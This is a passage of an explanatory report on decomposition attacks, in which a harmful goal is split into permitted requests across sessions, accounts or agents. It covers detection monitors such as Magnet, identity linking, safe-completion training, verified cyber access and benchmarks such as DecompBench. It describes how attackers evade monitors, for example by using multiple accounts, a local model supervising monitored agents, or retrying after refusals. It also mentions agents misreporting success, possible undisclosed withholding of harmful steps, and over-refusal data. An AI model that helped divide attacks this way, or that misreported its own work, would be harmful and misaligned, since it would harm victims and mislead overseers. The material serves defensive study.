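Liao and colleagues also proved a result about how a model's accuracy affects this danger. Suppose an attacker asks k permitted questions and combines the answers. Let R be the probability that the combination is something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned the training data's pattern of answers perfectly. Let Δ be the deployed model's excess loss, which measures how much worse it predicts those answers than the ideal model does. If Δ is the same on average for every question, then

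|R − R*| ≤ √(k × Δ ÷ 2).

The proof has three steps. First, the excess loss equals the average divergence between the two models' answers, where divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Second, the divergences over k separate answers add up to k × Δ. Third, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two models, and combining the answers can't increase that difference.

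For example, with five questions and an excess loss of 0.01 for each, the right-hand side is about 0.16. If the ideal model would give a forbidden result 30% of the time, the deployed model's rate lies between 14% and 46%. This range narrows around 30% as the excess loss shrinks.

The bound does not imply that better models are always more dangerous. A model whose risk starts above R* would become safer as it approached R*. If the training data contained nothing that could add up to a forbidden result, R* would be zero. The bound also does not give the value of R*, which nobody knows for real attacks.

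The bound may also be too loose to use on long answers. The excess loss applies to a whole answer, so small errors on each word add up. Once k × Δ reaches 2, the bound allows any risk from zero to one. Safety training loosens it further, because a model trained to refuse departs by design from the pattern in its training data.

The experiment with 600 harmful goals gives more direct evidence about model size. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the divided questions and partly refused another 19%. A partial refusal can still leave an attacker with usable material, which is a reason to record what the model supplied as well as whether it refused.

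### Counting components

Magnet ignores what users say they want. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and checks them against a list of components that experts have written in advance. It records a 1 for each component the session produced and a 0 for each it did not. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the records of separate sessions, the user's inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

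where OR gives a 1 if any session has a 1 in that position. A harmless session therefore adds nothing, and neither does a second copy of a component. Magnet flags the user when V contains a chosen share of the components required for any attack on the list.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios against a detector that judged each session alone and a compression detector that kept a user's 20 most suspicious messages. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash to make their judgements. The researchers reported recall, the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, alongside precision. They combined the two in an F1 score:

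F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everybody or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% (calculated from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

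These percentages are consistent with a set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. With a set of that size, Magnet would have caught 126 of the harmful ones, compression 121 and the single-session detector 75. Connecting the sessions made a large difference, but the choice between the two ways of connecting them changed the outcome in only about five cases.

The labels may also have favoured Magnet. Isak and Dressman counted an attack as successful if the user obtained at least half of the items on a checklist, and Magnet detects attacks by checking how much of a similar list a user has obtained.

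When Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to the attacks in their noise test, all the detectors performed about as well as before, and the researchers describe them as "relatively invariant" to such dilution. This result doesn't support the claim in their introduction that the compression detector loses its ability to discriminate when harmless sessions dilute an attack.

Their evidence against compression comes from a different test, in which they filled the history with copies of one harmful session. With 25 copies, compression's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, compression's recall was 71% and Magnet's was 62%, so the results don't show a consistent advantage for Magnet.

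The comparison also provides little evidence about Azarafrooz's memory. Isak and Dressman present their compression detector as a version of it, but Azarafrooz's design holds 50 fragments instead of 20 and ranks them differently. A compression detector that discarded duplicates before ranking might avoid much of the damage from copying.

### When a developer and an attacker reach the same count

Suppose a known attack needs five components, A to E, and a monitor raises an alarm when a user has obtained four. One user is developing backup software and another is preparing an attack.

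| Session | Developer obtains | Developer's count | Attacker obtains | Attacker's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | A again | 1 | Nothing on the list | 1 |
| 3 | B and C | 3 | A | 2 |
| 4 | Nothing on the list | 3 | C | 3 |
| 5 | D | 4 (alarm) | D | 4 (alarm) |

After the fifth session, both inventories read 11110. The monitor has recognised every component correctly, and it still can't distinguish the two users.

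Moving the threshold doesn't help much. An alarm at three would flag the attacker one session earlier and the developer two sessions earlier. An alarm at five would not flag a developer who never needs E, but it would flag the attacker only after they had the last component. An attacker who wrote E themselves or got it elsewhere would never trigger it.

One improvement would be to weight the components by how strongly they indicate harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of attackers and 60% of backup developers eventually obtain A to D. Obtaining all four would then multiply the odds of harm by only 1.5. If half of the attackers who get that far also obtain E, but only one in 100 of the developers does, then E multiplies the odds by another 50. A monitor that only counted components would give E the same weight as each of the others. Isak and Dressman suggest adding weights in future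 work.

The monitor could also look for evidence that an inventory of components leaves out:

- **What each component does in detail.** Separate entries for deleting expired backups and deleting all of them would be more informative than one for "deletes backups", though experts would have more to write and the model would have finer judgements to make.
- **Who can restore the data.** Any session that shows customers holding their own keys would support the developer's explanation.
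- **Whether the user's explanations agree.** Someone might describe the work as a backup product in one session and a school exercise in another. Only a monitor that connects sessions can notice the contradiction, although a careful attacker can repeat the same story every time.
- **Authorisation that someone has checked.** A vetted company account would help, but it doesn't show what an employee will do with the code, or whether a thief is using the account.

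Some of this evidence should reduce suspicion, but nothing can remove a component from Magnet's inventory. This makes it hard for a user to hide harmful work among harmless sessions, but it also means that evidence of a legitimate project can't lower the count. A company would need to record such evidence separately or have a person review the case.

Isak and Dressman's test can't show how often Magnet would flag the backup developer. Their harmless scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of general conversations, and from failed attacks. Neither source is likely to contain many people building legitimate products from the same components. Among the four designs, the closest comparison is Azarafrooz's test on harmless work that resembled an attack, in which the compressed memory raised three false alarms in 14 series. However, those series imitated the pattern of an attack across sessions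 rather than a programmer's need for dual-use functions.

### People with several accounts

The buffer and the capability inventory both depend on a company knowing which sessions belong to the same person. An attacker with two accounts gets two inventories, and it's possible that neither will set off the alarm. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes effort, such as arranging new payment details and passing new checks, and that the changes may themselves look unusual. They suggest that AI companies could verify customers somewhat as banks do.

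Some of the same researchers later tried to detect attacks without knowing who owned each account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar sessions from different users. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then places the request in the nearest group and adds up the highest scores there. If the total crosses a threshold, a model reads the related sessions together and decides whether they form one attack.

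The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises that were divided among agents and hidden in a large amount of ordinary coding and web traffic. It detected the attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They imagined three accounts that each request a different component. In one case, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to strangers. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, the company's records are identical, and no analysis of them can determine which case is real, because the answers are combined somewhere else.

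They then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same components that the attacks needed, so this test is much closer to the backup developer's problem. To count as usable, a policy could block no more than 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either blocked too many or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the policies, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time and always succeeded within two attempts.

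One of the ten policies had an exact record of which component each request would supply, which made it equivalent to an error-free capability inventory. It failed too, because identifying every component correctly is not enough if the company can't tell who is collecting them.

The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. The grouping monitor had to pick out attacks from general coding and web sessions, while Sun and colleagues tested policies on requests from people who wanted the same components as attackers for legitimate reasons. A coding service would have both kinds of customer, so a monitor might work well on average and still treat backup and security developers badly.

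Sun and colleagues did find one favourable case, in which the legitimate users who need these components have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. Account age can then separate the two groups. This advantage disappears when attackers can try again after each refusal, because they learn which requests get through. In the simulations, an attacker who learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan. The researchers conclude that a company needs something beyond its request logs, such as reliable identification, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

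Linking accounts creates new false alarms, because legitimate teams also coordinate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examined attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. One monitor flagged a harmless evaluation of the model 97% of the time when the testers spread it over ten accounts, and 42% of the time when they used three. A monitor might also flag a software company whose developers each work on one part of a backup product.

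### Other providers, local models and unlisted attacks

Better identity checks at one company don't reveal what a user obtained from another. In the five-component example, a user who got three components from one provider and two from a second would keep both inventories below four. Isak and Dressman expect, but did not test, that attackers could also do better by sending each part to the model least likely to refuse it. Companies would have to share records to close this gap, which would give more companies access to users' histories.

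A model on the attacker's own machine leaves no record with any company. It can hold the plan and write some components itself. In the experiments with distributed agents, an open model solved none of the hard cybersecurity tasks alone but 37–40% when it supervised agents running on GPT-5.2. The monitor saw only the supervised agents' work, which the open model had described to them as ordinary engineering.

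Stateful monitoring is therefore most useful when attackers get the hardest components from a model the company can observe, as the UK-based ransomware seller apparently did. As open models improve, attackers will need to request fewer of these components from monitored models.

Magnet also can't detect an attack until an expert has listed its components. Isak and Dressman compare this limit to that of traditional antivirus software. The buffer and the retrieval system don't need a list, because they use a model to assess whether the collected requests look harmful. They could detect a new kind of attack, but they give a reviewer less to check than Magnet, which can report that a user has obtained four of five named components.

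### What the histories cost in privacy

Every design requires a company to examine sessions that are almost all innocent. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that people who used assistants with memory worried about leaks and about companies using their conversations for other purposes. Those with technical backgrounds also feared that someone could combine scattered details to identify them, which is close to what a monitor that connects sessions is designed to do.

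Logs and monitoring tools can also expose private information to staff who should not see it, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call "secondary leakage" in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They recommend masking sensitive details before storage and checking who reads the logs. But masking may hinder detection if it removes the file name or web address that connects two sessions.

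The four designs differ in what they store about users. Liao and colleagues' system needs a searchable bank of past requests, and they say a company would have to settle questions of consent, retention and access before using it. The buffer and the compressed memory hold less text, but they are designed to keep the passages that look worst out of context. Magnet could store far less. With a list of 200 components, a user's inventory would take 25 bytes, although a model would still have to read every output to fill it in.

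Storing so little makes mistakes harder to correct. An inventory that reads 11110 doesn't show why the user wanted the components, so a reviewer would need the original sessions to judge the backup developer fairly. The developer can't use those sessions to explain the work if the company has deleted them, but keeping them removes much of the privacy advantage.

Expiry dates on inventory entries would limit how long someone could remain under suspicion, but they would also help patient attackers. If a company cleared each component from the inventory after 90 days, a user who collected one every month would never have more than three or four on record. A permanent inventory would catch that user, along with many developers who collected the same components over years of ordinary work. Stolen accounts make a permanent inventory more troubling, because the components a thief obtains would count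 against the account's owner.

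## Choosing a response when intent is unclear

A company that can't tell a backup developer from an attacker still has to respond to both. It has options besides helping in full or refusing. The table lists eight responses from lightest to heaviest.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost to a legitimate user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in full | Ordinary software needs the function, and misuse would add little harm | None | An attacker gets a working component |
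| Ask a question | A missing detail would change the code | A short delay | The user lies |
| Help with a safer version | A change of design would remove most of the harmful use | The program may lack something the user needs | The user changes the code back |
| Explain without running anything | The action is more dangerous than the knowledge | The user has to do the work | The user does it elsewhere |
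| Require verification | Professionals often need the help, but it is dangerous in other hands | Paperwork, waiting and less privacy | Somebody steals or misuses a verified account |
| Refer to human review | The evidence conflicts, and a mistake either way would be costly | Delay, and a stranger reads the work | The reviewer is too slow or sees too little |
| Refuse | The user states a harmful purpose, or the combination has almost no legitimate use | Lost work | The user rewords or divides the request |
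| Suspend the account | Harmful requests form a pattern | Loss of access, even for unrelated work | The attacker opens another account, or the owner suffers for a thief's requests |

Questions are most useful when the answer changes the code. OpenAI's rule against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse still allows ordinary design questions, such as "Who should be able to restore the files?" If an attacker replies that customers will hold their own keys, the assistant writes the program that way, and the attacker has to alter it before using it for extortion.

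A company can also vary its response by account. OpenAI may monitor a risky account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, a stricter setting refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work that the model normally allows. A developer flagged by mistake would therefore get more refusals for the same work. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

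A developer can also soften refusals by letting users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI did this to reduce the burden on legitimate users of GPT-5.6. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. Retrying suits someone writing backup software, whose encryption routine doesn't need the strongest model, but an attacker who wants the same routine can retry too.

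The choice among these responses depends on what each one costs an honest user and how much harm it leaves possible. Let p be the probability that the user intends harm, C the cost of the response to a legitimate user, and H the harm that a harmful user can still do afterwards. Then

expected loss = (1 − p) × C + p × H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that helping in full costs an honest user nothing but allows an attacker to do $500 of harm. A safer version costs the honest user $2 and allows $200 of harm. A refusal costs the honest user $10 and still allows $100 of harm, because an attacker can find some of the code elsewhere. Helping in full is then best if the probability that the user is an attacker is below about 0.7%, the safer version is best from there to about 7.4%, and refusing is best above that.

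### Training models to give safe and useful answers

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use the middle option. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice with an example from an earlier model, o3, which gave full electrical details for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge requests by the intent their wording suggested, but the danger came from the information in the answer.

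The new method, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards examples with unsafe answers. The model being trained learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy text, so it has to learn how the policy applies. It learns to choose among a full answer, high-level help without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

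The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training strengthens those that score well. One grader scores safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

An answer with a severe violation gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because it doesn't help. The model can get a high reward by doing the task safely or, if it can't, by offering relevant alternatives.

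Multiplying the scores can also reward an answer that is slightly less safe but more useful. Suppose a completely safe overview scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. A more detailed answer with a minor violation might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63. Training would then favour the more detailed answer. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline cases.

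OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour as well. Its models used to refuse requests that resembled a search for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The models should still refuse when a user states a harmful aim, as the Model Spec requires.

Yuan and colleagues compared models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, using another model to grade them. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, but these two released models differed in many ways. The researchers also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The one with the new training was also safer on dual-use prompts, which is better evidence that the training caused the improvement.

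People also compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Judged safe: refusal training | Judged safe: safe-completion training | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

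GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The one setback was on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the experimental model with the new training was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. The automated grader's scale gave a bare refusal the lowest possible helpfulness score, so some of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from the scale itself.

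The main results don't separate requests for code from other requests. Leaving steps out of a program would break it, so a safer version usually needs a different design, such as one that gives the owner a recovery key.

In later models, the method covers actions as well as answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult safety prompts, and tested whether an agent's actions were safe as well as its final message. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse prohibited cybersecurity tasks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) offers a similar compromise that doesn't change when a model refuses, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

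### Whether partial answers supply usable fragments

An answer that leaves out the most dangerous details can still give an attacker a component. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results can't show what someone could build from several safe ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the risks from GPT-6 Astra that users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole.

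The objection changes the expected-loss calculation. Suppose the safer version leaves $450 of possible harm instead of $200, because an attacker can easily supply what is missing. The safer version is then never the best choice. Helping in full is better when p is below about 2.4%, and refusing is better above that. The safer version is worth giving only if it withholds something the attacker would struggle to replace.

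This makes the objection stronger for code than for explanations, since a working function is already a part of a program.

Refusing more often doesn't solve the problem, since a harmful task that has been divided well may give the model no reason to refuse any part of it. OpenAI argued in the GPT-5.6 system card that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that defeating the safeguards at every one would take rapidly increasing effort. That argument works when the individual requests break the rules, so it doesn't cover an attack decomposed into requests that the rules allow.

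### Writing code and running it

An assistant can write a deletion routine without deleting anything, but an agent that runs it on a company's server can destroy data immediately if it has misunderstood the user or been lied to. Linder and colleagues gave their lowest risk rating to a request to tighten an organisation's cloud permissions, partly because the user hadn't asked the agent to apply the changes. They also consider how easily the harm could be reversed. At the lowest rating, a victim can undo it with little effort, while at medium risk, recovery takes months and may be incomplete.

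An operator can limit what an agent does without knowing why the user wants it done. Permissions restrict the systems and files the agent can reach, and a sandbox isolates the agent so that its mistakes do little damage. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises security teams to keep agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems and actions are authorised.

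OpenAI also encourages these teams to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out. This helps only if the agent accepts the reviewer's decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block in tests that began just after the reviewer had blocked an action.

Before an irreversible action, the agent can ask the user for confirmation. This protects honest users from an agent that does more than they wanted. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 tended to do this more than GPT-5.5, though it rarely did so. Confirmation won't stop an extortionist, who will approve the deletion. To protect the data's owner, the request has to reach the owner or someone who acts for them, such as the administrator responsible for the backups.

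The check also has to come before the action. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised agent behaviour runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. That delay may be acceptable for a reversible change, but not for deleting the only copy of a file.

These controls no longer apply when a user takes a program that an assistant wrote and tested in a sandbox and runs it on a stranger's computer. They also depend on whoever sets up the agent, and a criminal running an operation like JADEPUFFER has no reason to restrict the agent.

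### Verified access in late 2026

When intent remains unclear, a company can find out more about the person. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April it was moving from restricting what its models do to checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI's scheme is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products, and has two levels. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October.

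| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals in defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing, and models trained for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
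| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Applicants for the higher levels must provide more evidence. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's internal testing team to show that the company has a security programme and that the team has relevant qualifications or experience. The team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This comes close to checking authorisation, but the team is making a promise about future tests, and the model can't verify that any particular test was approved.

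Approved users still face many restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things, at every level. In a September 2026 email about the programme, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the user's status. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) ruled out creating malware, stealing data, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also says that approval doesn't authorise work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test.

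Both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations, and by default its staff can review what the automatic systems flag. At OpenAI, approval doesn't exempt a customer from data retention. Because a thief could take over an approved account, OpenAI has required individual users to have a physical security key since September.

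Approved users may be able to get around the remaining blocks more easily than the rules suggest. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton says he received Anthropic's approval within a few days, but ransomware was still excluded. Helton thought the controls on writing it looked like "more of a suggestion" than a firm barrier.

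### Who gains and who is left out

Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, verified access through Daybreak Blue raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for writing code that proves a vulnerability is exploitable, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on an organisation's defences. It still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of that kind of request.

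These figures show that approved users get more help, but not how many systems defenders repaired as a result or whether any approved user caused harm.

Individuals can't get all of these gains. By the end of November, OpenAI was giving Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval, which individuals can't apply for. Individuals could still get fewer refusals on some other models, including GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic offers individuals its newest models through Defense Access, but that level doesn't cover penetration testing.

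Students have no separate route into either programme. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, which may be difficult for someone still learning, and its programme isn't available on the free plan. Independent researchers are better served, since Anthropic lists them among the intended users of Defense Access, along with open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters.

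A small testing company without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm or a tester working alone can't meet those conditions. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* describes subsidised access for nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. The subsidy helps small organisations pay for the service, but it doesn't help those without a track record qualify.

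Mistakes are hard to correct when a company controls access. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It had also removed some individuals' access by a technical error, and didn't guarantee that reapplying would restore it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and approved users can report blocks they think are wrong.

Strict checks are easier to justify for tools that attack live systems than for malware analysis. One wrongly approved user of an attack tool could damage many systems, whereas malware analysis is less useful to attackers, and beginners need to practise it.

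### A backup product

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to write backup software that encrypts files and deletes expired copies. Verification doesn't suit this request, because neither company lists writing backup software among its programme's intended uses. Anthropic also says that everyday secure development doesn't require approval. If a monitor blocks this developer, the company needs to correct the monitor instead of asking the developer for a security certificate.

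The assistant should help fully. Both functions are normal in backup software, and nothing in the request suggests that the owner will lose access to the data. The assistant can ask who should hold the recovery key and how long to keep each copy, since it needs the answers to write good code. It can also make the program check that a newer copy restores correctly before deleting an old one, and log every deletion.

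An honest developer loses little by including these features, because customers would want them anyway. A skilled attacker could remove them, but that might be harder for someone who depends on the assistant for the difficult parts, as the UK-based ransomware seller apparently did.

The assistant shouldn't insist that customers hold the only key. Some businesses pay a provider to keep a key so that they don't lose the archive if they forget a password. In that case, the product should show customers who holds the key and how to get their data back.

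If an agent is also going to run the program, it should first try it on sample files in a sandbox. On a live server, it should show the administrator which copies it intends to delete and wait for approval. It could also keep expired copies in a holding area for a few days before deleting them permanently. This would take some storage but allow mistakes to be reversed.

The right response changes if the user asks for more.

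| What the user adds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Deletion of every copy, including the latest | Ask what the owner will restore from; on a live system, do nothing until the owner approves |
| A feature that hides the program from the computer's owner | Refuse the feature and reconsider the rest of the project |
| A demand for payment in return for the files | Refuse the whole project and refer the account to a person |

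If the user wants to delete every copy because a company is retiring a server, the assistant could offer a separate erasure tool that the owner runs, so that the backup product itself cannot delete everything.

Once the user asks for a ransom demand, the assistant should stop helping, even with encryption code it would have written before. A reviewer should still read the conversation before suspending the account, because the user might be testing a ransomware detector or the account might be stolen. If the user returns in new sessions to get the remaining parts, the case for suspension is much stronger.

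## Testing whether harmful combinations are caught

To test whether an assistant would catch a divided attack, researchers need tasks whose harm lies only in the combination. If the whole isn't clearly harmful, a model may be right to help with it. If one part is openly harmful, a model can pass by reacting to that part alone. Researchers should also test the models on the undivided tasks, since a low refusal rate on the parts means little if the models also accept the whole.

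### Measuring harm, refusal and inability

An agent's log can omit the harm it did. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software package that secretly sends passwords to another server. The agent's log shows an ordinary installation, and only the other server's records show the theft. The benchmark therefore checks files, databases and server records, as Steinberg and Gal did when they attacked the finished applications.

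A test must also distinguish refusal from inability. In *AgentHarm*, an older collection of harmful agent tasks, the score depends on how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The score can't show whether the model refused the tasks or failed at them. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) demonstrates the same problem in tests of agents that operate phones. When the researchers removed the agents' screenshots, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

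V3AST-Bench deals with this by giving each of its 212 risky tasks a harmless twin that requires similar work. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins in all four attempts. It caused harm in at least one of four attempts on 20.9% of the matching risky tasks, so between 5.2% and 20.9% of single attempts caused harm. One weakness of the twins is that an agent that wrongly refuses one looks the same as an agent that can't do the work.

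Harmless cases are needed for scoring too, and the F1 score protects less well than it seems to against a detector that flags everything. If a share π of the cases is harmful, flagging all of them gives

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

Wang and colleagues calculated that flagging every case as harmful would score 0.690 on a test where 52.7% of the cases were harmful. That is higher than five of the 21 models they compared. About half of the scenarios in Isak and Dressman's test of Magnet appear to have been harmful, so flagging every user would have scored about 67%. The detector that judged each session alone scored 61%.

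### DecompBench

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) present DecompBench, a test of divided tasks that they published in June and revised in October. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, set in a simulated workplace with a code repository, a database and a file-sharing server. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks. Ransomware is one objective within one category, so the overall results are not an estimate for ransomware.

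The researchers gave each agent every task whole, then gave it the same task in three to nine parts, six on average. They cleared the conversation history between parts to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Changes to files and databases remained, so later parts could build on earlier ones.

A task counted as complete only if the environment met all the task's checkpoints, such as the presence of a particular database entry. Programs alone checked three-quarters of the roughly 1,030 checkpoints, and GPT-4o judged the rest, including whether a forged document was convincing. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of a sample of 150. At that rate, GPT-4o would misjudge about 22 checkpoints in a run, which could change the outcome of at most 22 tasks, or 9%, much less than the differences in the table.

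| Model | Whole tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Divided tasks refused | Divided tasks completed | Divided tasks neither refused nor completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
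| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. A divided task counts as refused if the model declined any of its parts.

Six of the models refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of the divided ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole and 42.7–68.3% when given them in parts. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused few of the whole tasks, so its refusal rate could not drop as much.

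### Why most of the remaining tasks failed

Depending on the model, 68–97% of the divided tasks that the agents didn't complete were ones they were unable to do. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted these failures into eight main causes, and no cause explained more than 30% of any agent's failures. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example by sending a database a badly formed command. In one case, an agent misread a value left by an earlier part and reported success throughout, but the environment contained none of the changes the task required. A test that relied on the agent's reports would have counted that attack as complete.

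GPT-5-mini failed 198 times because it was unable to complete the task, and in 57% of those failures its first error came in the last third of the parts. A more reliable model, or an attacker who fixed the mistake by hand, might have finished many of these tasks.

The two strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer divided tasks than the companies' smaller models, but safer judgement explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 percentage points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. About 8 of those points came from additional refusals and the other 17 from additional failures. After reading the agents' records, the researchers attributed these failures to overthinking.

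"Inability" is also the leftover category for every task that an agent neither completed nor openly refused. If a model deliberately left out a harmful step without saying so, DecompBench would record that as inability.

Partial completion is even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine tasks, yet 13.7% of the checkpoints, or about 140, were met. If they all came from those nine tasks, each task would need about 16 checkpoints, but the average is four. Some of the met checkpoints therefore almost certainly belong to tasks that the model refused. The model may have acted before refusing, or some checkpoints may not require a harmful act.

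### Whether the parts really looked harmless

The researchers checked all 1,522 parts with three guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 rated 97.3% of the parts harmless on average, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. One person also labelled 150 randomly chosen parts and agreed with the guard models 94.7–98.7% of the time.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because almost every label was "harmless". Two raters who each labelled a random 97% of the parts harmless would agree about 94% of the time. It would be more useful to know how often the person and the guard models agreed on the suspicious parts, but a sample of 150 would contain only about five of those.

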